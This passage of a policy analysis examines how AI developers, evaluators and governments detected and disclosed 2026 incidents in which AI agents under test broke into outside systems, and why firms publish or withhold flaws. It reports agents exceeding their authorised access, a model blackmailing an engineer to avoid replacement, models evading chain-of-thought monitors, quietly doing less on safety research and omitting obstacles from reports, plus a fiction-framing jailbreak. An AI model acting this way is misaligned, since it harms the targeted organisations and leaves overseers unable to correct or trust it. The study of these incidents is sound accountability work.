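Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 Gradient Flow survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they use for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance. The true shares may be lower if the people who answered tend to work at companies with an unusual interest in monitoring. Williams and Scurrell also cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, though some hospitals may monitor tools that came without one.

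Public documents cover more companies but contain less about testing. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the largest 100, 96 used AI in their operations or products, but 32 acknowledged no specific risk from AI. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies, plus or minus eight percentage points, acknowledged none.

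Unreliable performance is the AI risk closest to an ordinary failure mode. Only 18 of the largest 100 companies and an estimated 3.6% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged it, while 41 of the largest 100 acknowledged that AI might discriminate. Companies may find discrimination easier to write about because laws already forbid it, whereas saying that AI may be unreliable could put off customers.

The study by Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some measure against AI risks, while 68 acknowledged a specific risk. At least three companies therefore reported a measure without naming the risk it addressed. Companies seldom gave enough detail for the researchers to match measures to risks.

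A company may have tested its AI even if these documents don't mention it. For example, a bank might test its chatbot every week but leave this out of its annual report. A company might also publish good principles without testing anything. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied. The sample also excludes small firms and private companies such as OpenAI.

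US companies must tell investors about significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. These companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of new regulations or falling behind rivals, and a company could count towards the 43% without discussing whether its own AI worked.

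The researchers also read the filings of 50 companies closely and found a lot of standard wording. Meta, for example, told investors that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", which could be said of nearly any technology. The largest technology companies tended to blame social harms on other people's misuse and seldom acknowledged their own part. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limits. Fifty companies are too few to show how common these practices are, and the law requires companies to report only risks that matter to investors, so harm to customers may not qualify.

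Cognizant, which provides technology services to other businesses, was unusually frank in writing that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias could be complex and expensive enough to reduce its profit margins.

### Buyers and insurers with reasons to test

Large, repeat buyers often have more to gain from testing. If a hospital group plans to use the same product in 40 hospitals, a $40,000 test costs only $1,000 per hospital. The group can compare the vendor's promises with how the vendor's last product performed, and the vendor wants to win the next contract. The group can also ask the vendor to remove a ban on publishing test results from the contract. A vendor would probably refuse the same request from a small business such as a shoe shop.

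Large buyers are also more likely to have staff who can test a model. In an editorial published with the Michigan study, doctors and researchers in California called for outside validation of such models before hospitals adopted them widely. They wanted health systems to support data scientists who could do this work, Fierce Healthcare reported. Michigan Medicine had such researchers and tens of thousands of records to test the model on, but a rural clinic may have neither.

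An insurer that covers 1,000 shops can see which chatbots lead to the most claims, while each shop sees only its own complaints. The insurer could charge less to shops that test, or refuse to cover a product with a bad record. But if it charges every shop the same, insurance gives shops less reason to look for flaws, because they no longer pay for the harm. An insurer might also exclude AI from its policies, which would put the risk back on the shop without helping the shop measure it.

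A buyer with strict procurement rules can refuse to pay a vendor until its product passes a test. If the buyer asks 59 random questions and rejects any chatbot that gets one wrong, it will reject a chatbot with a 5% failure rate 95% of the time. But it will also reject one with a 1% failure rate 45% of the time, which might discourage good vendors from bidding. If the buyer instead asks 300 questions and allows up to seven failures, it will accept the better chatbot about 99% of the time and the worse one only about 2% of the time. The buyer has to choose the questions itself and keep them secret until the test so that the vendor can't rehearse them.

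## The break-ins by AI models under test in 2026: who knew, and when they said so

Between January and July 2026, AI models that developers were testing or training got into computer systems belonging to outside companies and the Australian government. The public can find out roughly when most of the models got in, when somebody noticed, when the victims found out and when everyone else did, which is unusual for AI flaws. Most of the dates come from the companies' posts, but those for the Australian case come largely from government emails that a minister later released.

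| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to victim | Publication | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI's post followed the victim's |
| Anthropic: three incidents in Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July; two of three victims reached by 30 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
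| Anthropic: a fourth incident in Irregular's tests | January | August | Not dated | After 31 August | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| OpenAI: Irregular's tests | Not dated | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Irregular's notice |
| Meta: Irregular's tests | Not dated | Late July, according to Irregular | Not dated | By early August | Unclear |
| Google: Irregular's tests | May | Late July, according to Irregular | Not dated | 18 September | Unclear; Bloomberg reported it |
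| OpenAI: UK AI Security Institute's tests | From 25 July | 28 July | Not dated | 4 August | The institute's notice to OpenAI on 3 August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian prime minister announced it |

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could therefore have kept secret only its own part in the attack. In the Medicare case, and in at least two of Anthropic's, the victims had noticed nothing, so the developer had much more control over whether anyone found out.

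### OpenAI's four incidents

OpenAI appears in four rows of the table, which are easy to confuse. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents at outside testers and said that both were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Only one of the two happened in tests run by Irregular, the commercial evaluator. Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target.

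The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services, but OpenAI does not describe a break-in like the one in Irregular's tests.

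*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the Medicare breach, which involved neither tester, happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation.

ComplexDiscovery argues that the summer's cases, which also involved Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, were distinct failures rather than repeats of the same escape. That is true of OpenAI's incidents, but the incidents at Irregular, which involved four developers, had a common cause.

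### What Irregular knew, and what it said

According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue, and said it had told the relevant developers in late July. This fits OpenAI's account that it heard from Irregular on 29 July. But Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular, on 27 July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company contained the problem after working with one of its customers. Irregular seems to have learned of its own mistake from Anthropic and warned OpenAI two days later.

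Irregular says it then waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing its post, out of respect for their own processes. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* mentions announcements by only three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so Google had apparently not yet commented. Readers who believed Irregular would have concluded that no fourth developer was involved. Irregular may have meant something narrower by "relevant customers", or its contract may have stopped it from saying more. The second possibility is hard to check because commercial evaluators' contracts are rarely public.

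The Record also reported that security experts complained the post left key questions unanswered. The post did not give the total number of incidents, for example. Adding up the developers' figures would not give a reliable total, because Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same real website. Anthropic counted three victims in July and Google confirmed three, but the two counts may overlap.

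Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its three incidents came from three different test scenarios. In all three, an internet connection was open without Anthropic or Irregular knowing. Irregular's claim that there was one underlying issue is therefore only partly right, because its post traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

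The common cause matters because, as Constantin points out, one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of their models would be evidence of what AI can do. By early August, Semafor had connected Irregular to the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI incidents, and reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests. The public learned of the Google incident about seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

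### Google's seven weeks

OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular. If Irregular told Google at about the same time, Google took roughly seven weeks.

Google may have needed the time to investigate. It may have thought another announcement would add little, because Anthropic had already described the fault and Irregular said it had made sure the affected parties were notified. It may also have hoped to avoid the headlines its competitors were getting. The dates alone don't establish which explanation is right.

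Meta's motives are just as hard to judge. It published within about two weeks of Irregular's late-July notice, but outsiders can't tell whether it disclosed the break-in quickly without knowing when the break-in happened and when, if ever, anyone notified the victim.

### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

Anthropic began looking through its records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and identified all three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April.

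Evidence of the break-ins had been in the records for about three months, but Anthropic, Irregular and the two victims Anthropic could reach had all missed the break-ins. A company can have evidence of a flaw without anyone there knowing about the flaw, so the date on a log does not show when the company learned of it.

The six runs were hard to find by chance. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Irregular says that the break-ins usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of hacking, so ordinary monitoring software flags behaviour that is part of the test.

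Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found the problem in about a day. It accepts that it and Irregular could have found it sooner by checking the internet connections before the tests, monitoring the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after its tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic appears to have been honestly unaware of the problem for three months, but better monitoring might have shortened that time considerably.

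Anthropic's quick first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody noticed it for about seven months. Anthropic found it in August because it was assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, and came across a set of runs with internet access that the first search had not covered.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, though it depends on how well Claude judges other versions of itself. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

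### What Anthropic got wrong in its first account

Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the three incidents, and some of what it published was too favourable to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). Its main reason was that the models had been told they were in a simulation and mostly seemed to believe it.

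Anthropic later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It said it should not have relied on the models' own writing to make such strong claims about their beliefs. For the worst incident, the July post reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but the later assessment said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

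Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly, which is plausible, since it had less than a week. But a company worried about its reputation might also make mistakes in its own favour, and Anthropic took care in the July post to explain how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

Anthropic itself published the correction, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment. It is not conclusive, because METR might have found the mistakes anyway. By then Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

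### The three stages of the Medicare delay

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

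The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 more before emailing the Australian government. The prime minister announced the breach 14 days after that email.

The record supports lack of detection as the explanation for the first stage. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That review covered billions of runs. As with Anthropic, one public incident led OpenAI to look for others.

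OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second stage to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying that the company was investigating and had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give people partial information. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misbehaving agents. Having so many organisations to notify could have slowed down each notice, though Kwon did not give this as the reason.

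Security concerns can't explain why OpenAI waited to tell the agency. Publishing details of an unfixed hole in a government website could have helped criminals, but telling the agency privately would have helped get it fixed. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, claimed that attackers now take about ten hours to exploit a weakness once someone has detected it, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure were 50 times longer, about three weeks, OpenAI's 29-day delay would have been too long.

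Legal caution and concern about reputation are possible motives for the second stage. OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack and had reason to fear publicity about another incident. HeadTopics also reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the company formally told the government. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time, so the meeting doesn't prove that he kept it from Marles.

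Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did not plan to hide the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. If OpenAI had wanted to keep it secret, it could have said nothing. But if OpenAI expected the breach to become known eventually, a quiet email would have been an easy way to ensure it could say it had told the government.

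The email could reflect either carelessness or caution. OpenAI sent it to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", but also said that one of its models had got into the system, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The released emails come from the government's files, so they can't establish what OpenAI's staff were thinking during the month before they wrote.

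### Why the Australian government waited

Australian officials were responsible for at least part of the last 14 days of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Services Australia first looked at OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

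Until the agency took the portal offline, it had a good security reason to keep quiet. After that, it was still checking its logs to make sure OpenAI had described everything the model did. It was also worried about publicity. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had promised to publish some other incidents within six business days, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them.

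Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, then wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to make anything public "without mutual agreement". This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a victim wanted to delay publication, but it does not show whether he made the request, whether OpenAI agreed, or whether OpenAI would otherwise have published sooner. McDonald had also spoken to the agency's chief lawyer that day about how to approach OpenAI. This is direct evidence that the government side took legal advice, but not that the lawyer recommended silence.

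Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell his government. The complaint was fair, but once told, his government took 14 days to tell the public, about half as long as OpenAI's known delay, although it did have a possible security hole to check and close during that time.

Anthropic also limited what it published to protect the organisations its models had attacked. It released one lightly redacted transcript but initially withheld the others. This explains why its July post lacked some details, but the victims didn't know about the incidents, so protecting them doesn't explain why the incidents stayed hidden before then.

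### What the official inquiries found

In September, US Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported that month. The inquiry could cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed with the three outside researchers.

Australia's inquiries had revealed more by December. At the October hearing, Kwon admitted that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Albanese had mentioned four in September, and Marles had said that only public information seemed to have been involved at the three other than Medicare. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its models and Australian government websites.

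The hearing also established that no Australian rule had required either company to tell the government. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that the decision was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. OpenAI therefore missed no legal deadline by staying silent for a month, though it fell short of its own later standards.

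A separate government review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November. The government called the breach unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it published the recommendations without the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The findings may contain details that would help an attacker, but without the findings, the public can't tell whether the review discovered why OpenAI waited from 12 August to 10 September.

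The emails came out on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They contain much more about the government's two weeks than about OpenAI's month. The Australian Federal Police could have looked into what happened inside the company, but told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

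## When publishing a weakness pays, and when withholding it is justified

Developers often publish damaging findings that nobody outside the company had asked for, which is the strongest evidence against the view that they hide whatever they can. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it did report a break-in that the victim had not noticed. Anthropic corrected its first account of its models' break-ins, which had been too favourable to the models. Disclosure can also be profitable, and secrecy is sometimes justified.

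### Damaging findings that developers published

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 that described the model blackmailing an engineer in a test. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model shared its values and was more capable. Anthropic disclosed in the card that it had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

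OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working they write out before answering. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model could evade this monitoring in its own tests, though mostly when testers told it to try. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credited the company for disclosing this in its launch material, but pointed out that it was selling a model with an unsolved problem.

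Two months later, OpenAI reported a less dramatic flaw. Astra sometimes did less work than researchers had asked for and didn't tell them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, labelling one as research on AI safety and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and 16% for the others. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation and found no sign that Astra was trying to sabotage safety research. An outsider would have struggled to discover the flaw, because the first clue was complaints from OpenAI's own researchers.

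OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear example of voluntary publication, because the public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It was less accurate about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain said it was hard to make a model persistent without also making it overstep.

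Jain spoke on the record, so OpenAI was not trying to keep the decision secret once the Journal had the story. But the coverage relies on the Journal's interview rather than a document with test results, and the Journal did not name the two evaluations. Political and legal pressure may also have influenced the decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing that week on rogue AI agents and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks. Still, giving up a launch is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a paragraph in a system card.

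In its system card for the next release, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to an acceptable level, but because the GPT-6.1 test results are missing, customers can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

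### What a company gains by publishing

Admitting a flaw can make a company's good results more believable. Suppose 40% of models have a serious flaw and their developers always find it. Half the developers publish such flaws, and the other half hide them. Out of 100 models, 80 will have clean system cards and 20 of those will be flawed, so a buyer who knows nothing about the developer has a 25% chance of getting a flawed model despite the clean card. A developer that has published a serious flaw before must be one of those that publish them, so buyers can trust its next clean card. If the flaw would cost a buyer $10,000, the buyer can afford to pay that developer $2,500 more.

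Publishing weaknesses works best with cautious repeat buyers, such as banks and hospitals. It also gives less candid companies a reason to imitate candid ones by publishing small flaws and hiding large ones.

Candour may also help companies recruit and keep staff. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies partly in response to employees' fears. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and that Anthropic's alignment lead publicly agreed with him about the danger. People with these worries may be more willing to work for a company that admits its models' faults, and more likely to quit and complain if it doesn't.

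Publishing dangers can also help a developer argue for the regulation it wants. In September 2026 OpenAI urged the US government to lead work on international technical standards for advanced AI. Such standards can protect the public and still help the company proposing them. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that compulsory testing would raise the fixed cost of releasing a model, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. But warnings don't always persuade the government. La Tercera reports that President Trump responded to the industry's warnings that month by calling fears about AI a hoax.

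The most direct benefit of publishing a weakness is that customers can protect themselves. If a laboratory knows that Astra may quietly do less on safety research, it can check Astra's work or switch to another model, as one OpenAI researcher did after several days without progress. The warning reduces use of Astra, but it may keep OpenAI from losing the customer altogether.

### Danger as an advertisement

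Alarming findings can also make a model sound powerful. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argued that alarming findings about what a model can do suit developers, because a model that could help with a cyberattack must be good at programming. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. Leicht adds that the same findings do well with journalists and on social media, and that a model misbehaving 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one misbehaving 50% of the time.

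The launch of GPT-6 Astra fits this description. On the day OpenAI published its warning about monitoring, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A reader could read the two statements together as claiming that Astra was almost too clever to control.

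But readers can't tell from the document whether a company published an alarming result because it is true or for the publicity. Labelling a model dangerous can also make it less appealing to customers. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking and gave it the company's strongest safeguards yet, and safeguards of this kind can annoy paying customers by refusing legitimate work. The blackmail result made Claude Opus 4 sound clever, but it may have put off companies deciding whether to let the model read their staff's email.

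If dangerous abilities help sell a model, we should expect firms to disclose them more readily than ordinary faults, such as inventing refund policies. Leicht offers no measurements, and it isn't clear that anyone has tested the claim. A researcher would need a company's internal records to test it, because system cards list only the flaws the company chose to publish. Suppose a developer knows of ten dangerous abilities and 200 ordinary faults, and publishes eight of the abilities and 40 of the faults. Its card would list five times as many faults as dangerous abilities, even though it had disclosed 80% of the abilities and only 20% of the faults.

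The available evidence is mixed. The large companies that Saeri and colleagues studied were more willing to acknowledge discrimination than unreliability, but most of them use AI rather than develop it. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4o's flattery, but only after users had noticed it. Its report on Astra's unfinished work is better evidence against the claim, because a model that skips part of a task would impress few customers.

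### When rivals expose each other

Competitors seem to have a strong reason to reveal weaknesses that a developer doesn't disclose. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) describes how this happens in other industries. In 2002 the Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reputedly after a tip from a competitor, and Sony lost $110 million in revenue. Rivals already own the testing equipment and often know which parts are likely to fail. A regulator might have to spend $200,000 to check one computer for six banned substances, but it can cheaply confirm a rival's report that names the faulty part.

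Their mathematical model predicts that this works best with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and good products, and with standards that matter to consumers. Weak firms escape scrutiny because rivals gain little from removing them from the market. Testing by the regulator can also backfire, because rivals then test less.

The leading AI developers are few, well known and equipped to test each other's models. The Dutch authorities took the PlayStation off the market, but no regulator was ready to do the same to a chatbot if a rival proved it had a flaw. A developer would usually have to take its evidence to customers instead. Plambeck and Taylor cite another economic model in which going to customers is less attractive, because the exposed firm may respond by cutting its prices.

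AI developers' models also share many flaws. Suppose there are five developers, and exposing a flaw in one model would move $10 million of sales equally to the other four. The developer that exposes it gains $2.5 million. But if there is a 60% chance that its own model has the same flaw and that somebody will then reveal it, at a cost of $5 million, its expected loss is $3 million, which exceeds the gain, so it would do better to keep quiet. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is $1 million and exposure pays. Rivals therefore have more reason to reveal a flaw that only one company has, such as a badly configured product, than a jailbreak that works on everyone's models. They also all have an interest in keeping quiet about anything that might frighten customers away from AI altogether.

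### The tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and in August both published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more wrong answers. Both companies let a competitor publish unflattering results about models they were selling. But companies that expect to repeat the exercise have a reason to soften their criticism, and neither could test an unreleased model.

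In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a formal agreement. Under the terms reported in Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026), each would get access to the other's commercial models and would not keep the data from its tests. Rai describes the talks as continuing, but Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting, writes that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information's headline is in the past tense, and its introduction refers to "the recent past" for a solution, which fits Ehsan's version better. OpenAI said that month that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but this work may not have involved testing each other's models.

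Ehsan suggests some obstacles, though they are guesses about this particular deal. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could train a cheaper copy on its answers, a practice called distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent that. A written warning from a rival could also become evidence in court if the developer ignored it. A company that joins such a scheme before its competitors takes on this risk alone.

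Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, sees the legal risk as an advantage. He proposed that developers give rivals access to models before release and let them warn the public about any dangers left unfixed. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports his view that the threat of civil or criminal claims would make such warnings risky to ignore. Testing before release could prevent harm that the OpenAI–Anthropic arrangement would have caught only afterwards. It would also give xAI an early look at its competitors' best models. Musk said those competitors had not accepted the idea.

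### What companies tell each other but not the public

Developers already share some flaws privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from attackers and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their defences or design better tests.

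If the graduate student reported her short-story trick to one member, the others could learn of it and protect their models before criminals found out, an advantage over both public disclosure and silence. But xAI and DeepSeek were not in the pilot, so their users would not benefit, although the forum plans to invite other developers. A chatbot inventing refund policies would probably not qualify, because the agreement focuses on severe risks.

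In its progress update, the forum says that sharing has made members' models safer, but it doesn't say how many flaws they shared, how many they fixed or how long the fixes took. Members could publish these totals without revealing any jailbreaks. If 150 of 400 shared flaws were still unfixed after six months, for example, members would have a common interest in not telling customers, who would want to know.

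The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report to the government. This is plausible, but companies that prefer not to report would say the same. A regulator could shield the act of sharing from penalties while still requiring companies to report any serious incident, however they learned of it.

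### Four good reasons for secrecy

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need every detail. A good reason for withholding something from one audience may not apply to another. The table applies this idea to four common reasons for secrecy, including privacy, which the guide does not discuss.

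| Reason for secrecy | What to withhold | What a company can still publish | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details would help attackers | Working prompts, attack code, weapons information | That the flaw exists, its severity, how often it appears and which products have it | A government institute or another affected developer |
| Publication would spoil a test | Most of the questions and answers | The subject, the method, sample questions, scores and the users a failure would affect | An evaluator that holds the questions |
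| Privacy | Names, conversations and identifying details | The kind of data exposed, the harm it could do and how many people it affects | A privacy regulator and the people affected |
| The result is unconfirmed | Guesses about the cause | What happened, how often, who may be at risk and what remains uncertain | An evaluator with access to the logs |

Publishing a jailbreak can help attackers, because it can be hard to describe one without giving it away. Anyone who reads "fictional framing defeats our safeguards" has most of what they need to repeat the student's trick. The developer could instead say that a known method obtained instructions for making a toxic gas in 3 of 3,000 attempts, and name the affected models. This reason for withholding details also weakens once every affected developer has fixed the flaw, which is why disclosure deadlines usually allow time for repairs.

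**Spoiled tests.** Developers can train a model on published questions or on similar ones generated from them, so ISED recommends keeping a large proportion of questions hidden. This doesn't justify hiding a bad score, because a company can publish its score without releasing the hidden questions, and an evaluator can use them to check it. If a model got 90% on 200 published questions but only 70% on 200 equally difficult hidden ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to luck.

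**Privacy.** A company whose model copied customer records can usually report this without naming the customers. Even a general description can identify a customer, for instance if only one hospital in a region uses the product. The company can then publish less, but it should still tell the hospital, because hiding the incident from the victims doesn't protect their privacy.

Withholding a result can be justified while it is unconfirmed, because an early report may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. OpenAI's researchers first complained about Astra's unfinished work on 20 August, two weeks before Astra's release, and the company published its findings 76 days after the complaints. It needed some of that time to build the paired tests. If it had announced every complaint immediately and nine in ten had proved mistaken, customers would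 soon have stopped paying attention.

A company can publish an uncertain result if it says how uncertain it is. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A company that suspects a flaw could report what it has seen, warn the customers most likely to be affected and promise an update by a fixed date. Waiting is easier to justify for a harmless oddity than for a fault that may already be damaging someone's work.

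Outsiders can't judge any of these reasons without seeing what the company withheld, so someone independent has to see it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do this, if they were free to tell the public when a redaction protected only the company's reputation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that no one in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess.

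## Laws, liability and audits that change the incentives

No law required Anthropic to let in an embedded evaluator. A law could change a developer's decisions by requiring it to test its models, requiring it to report what it finds, making outsiders more likely to reveal a flaw it has hidden, or making concealment more expensive. The rules in force in December 2026 do a little of each, but those written for the most advanced models mostly address rare catastrophes.

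### The rules at the end of 2026

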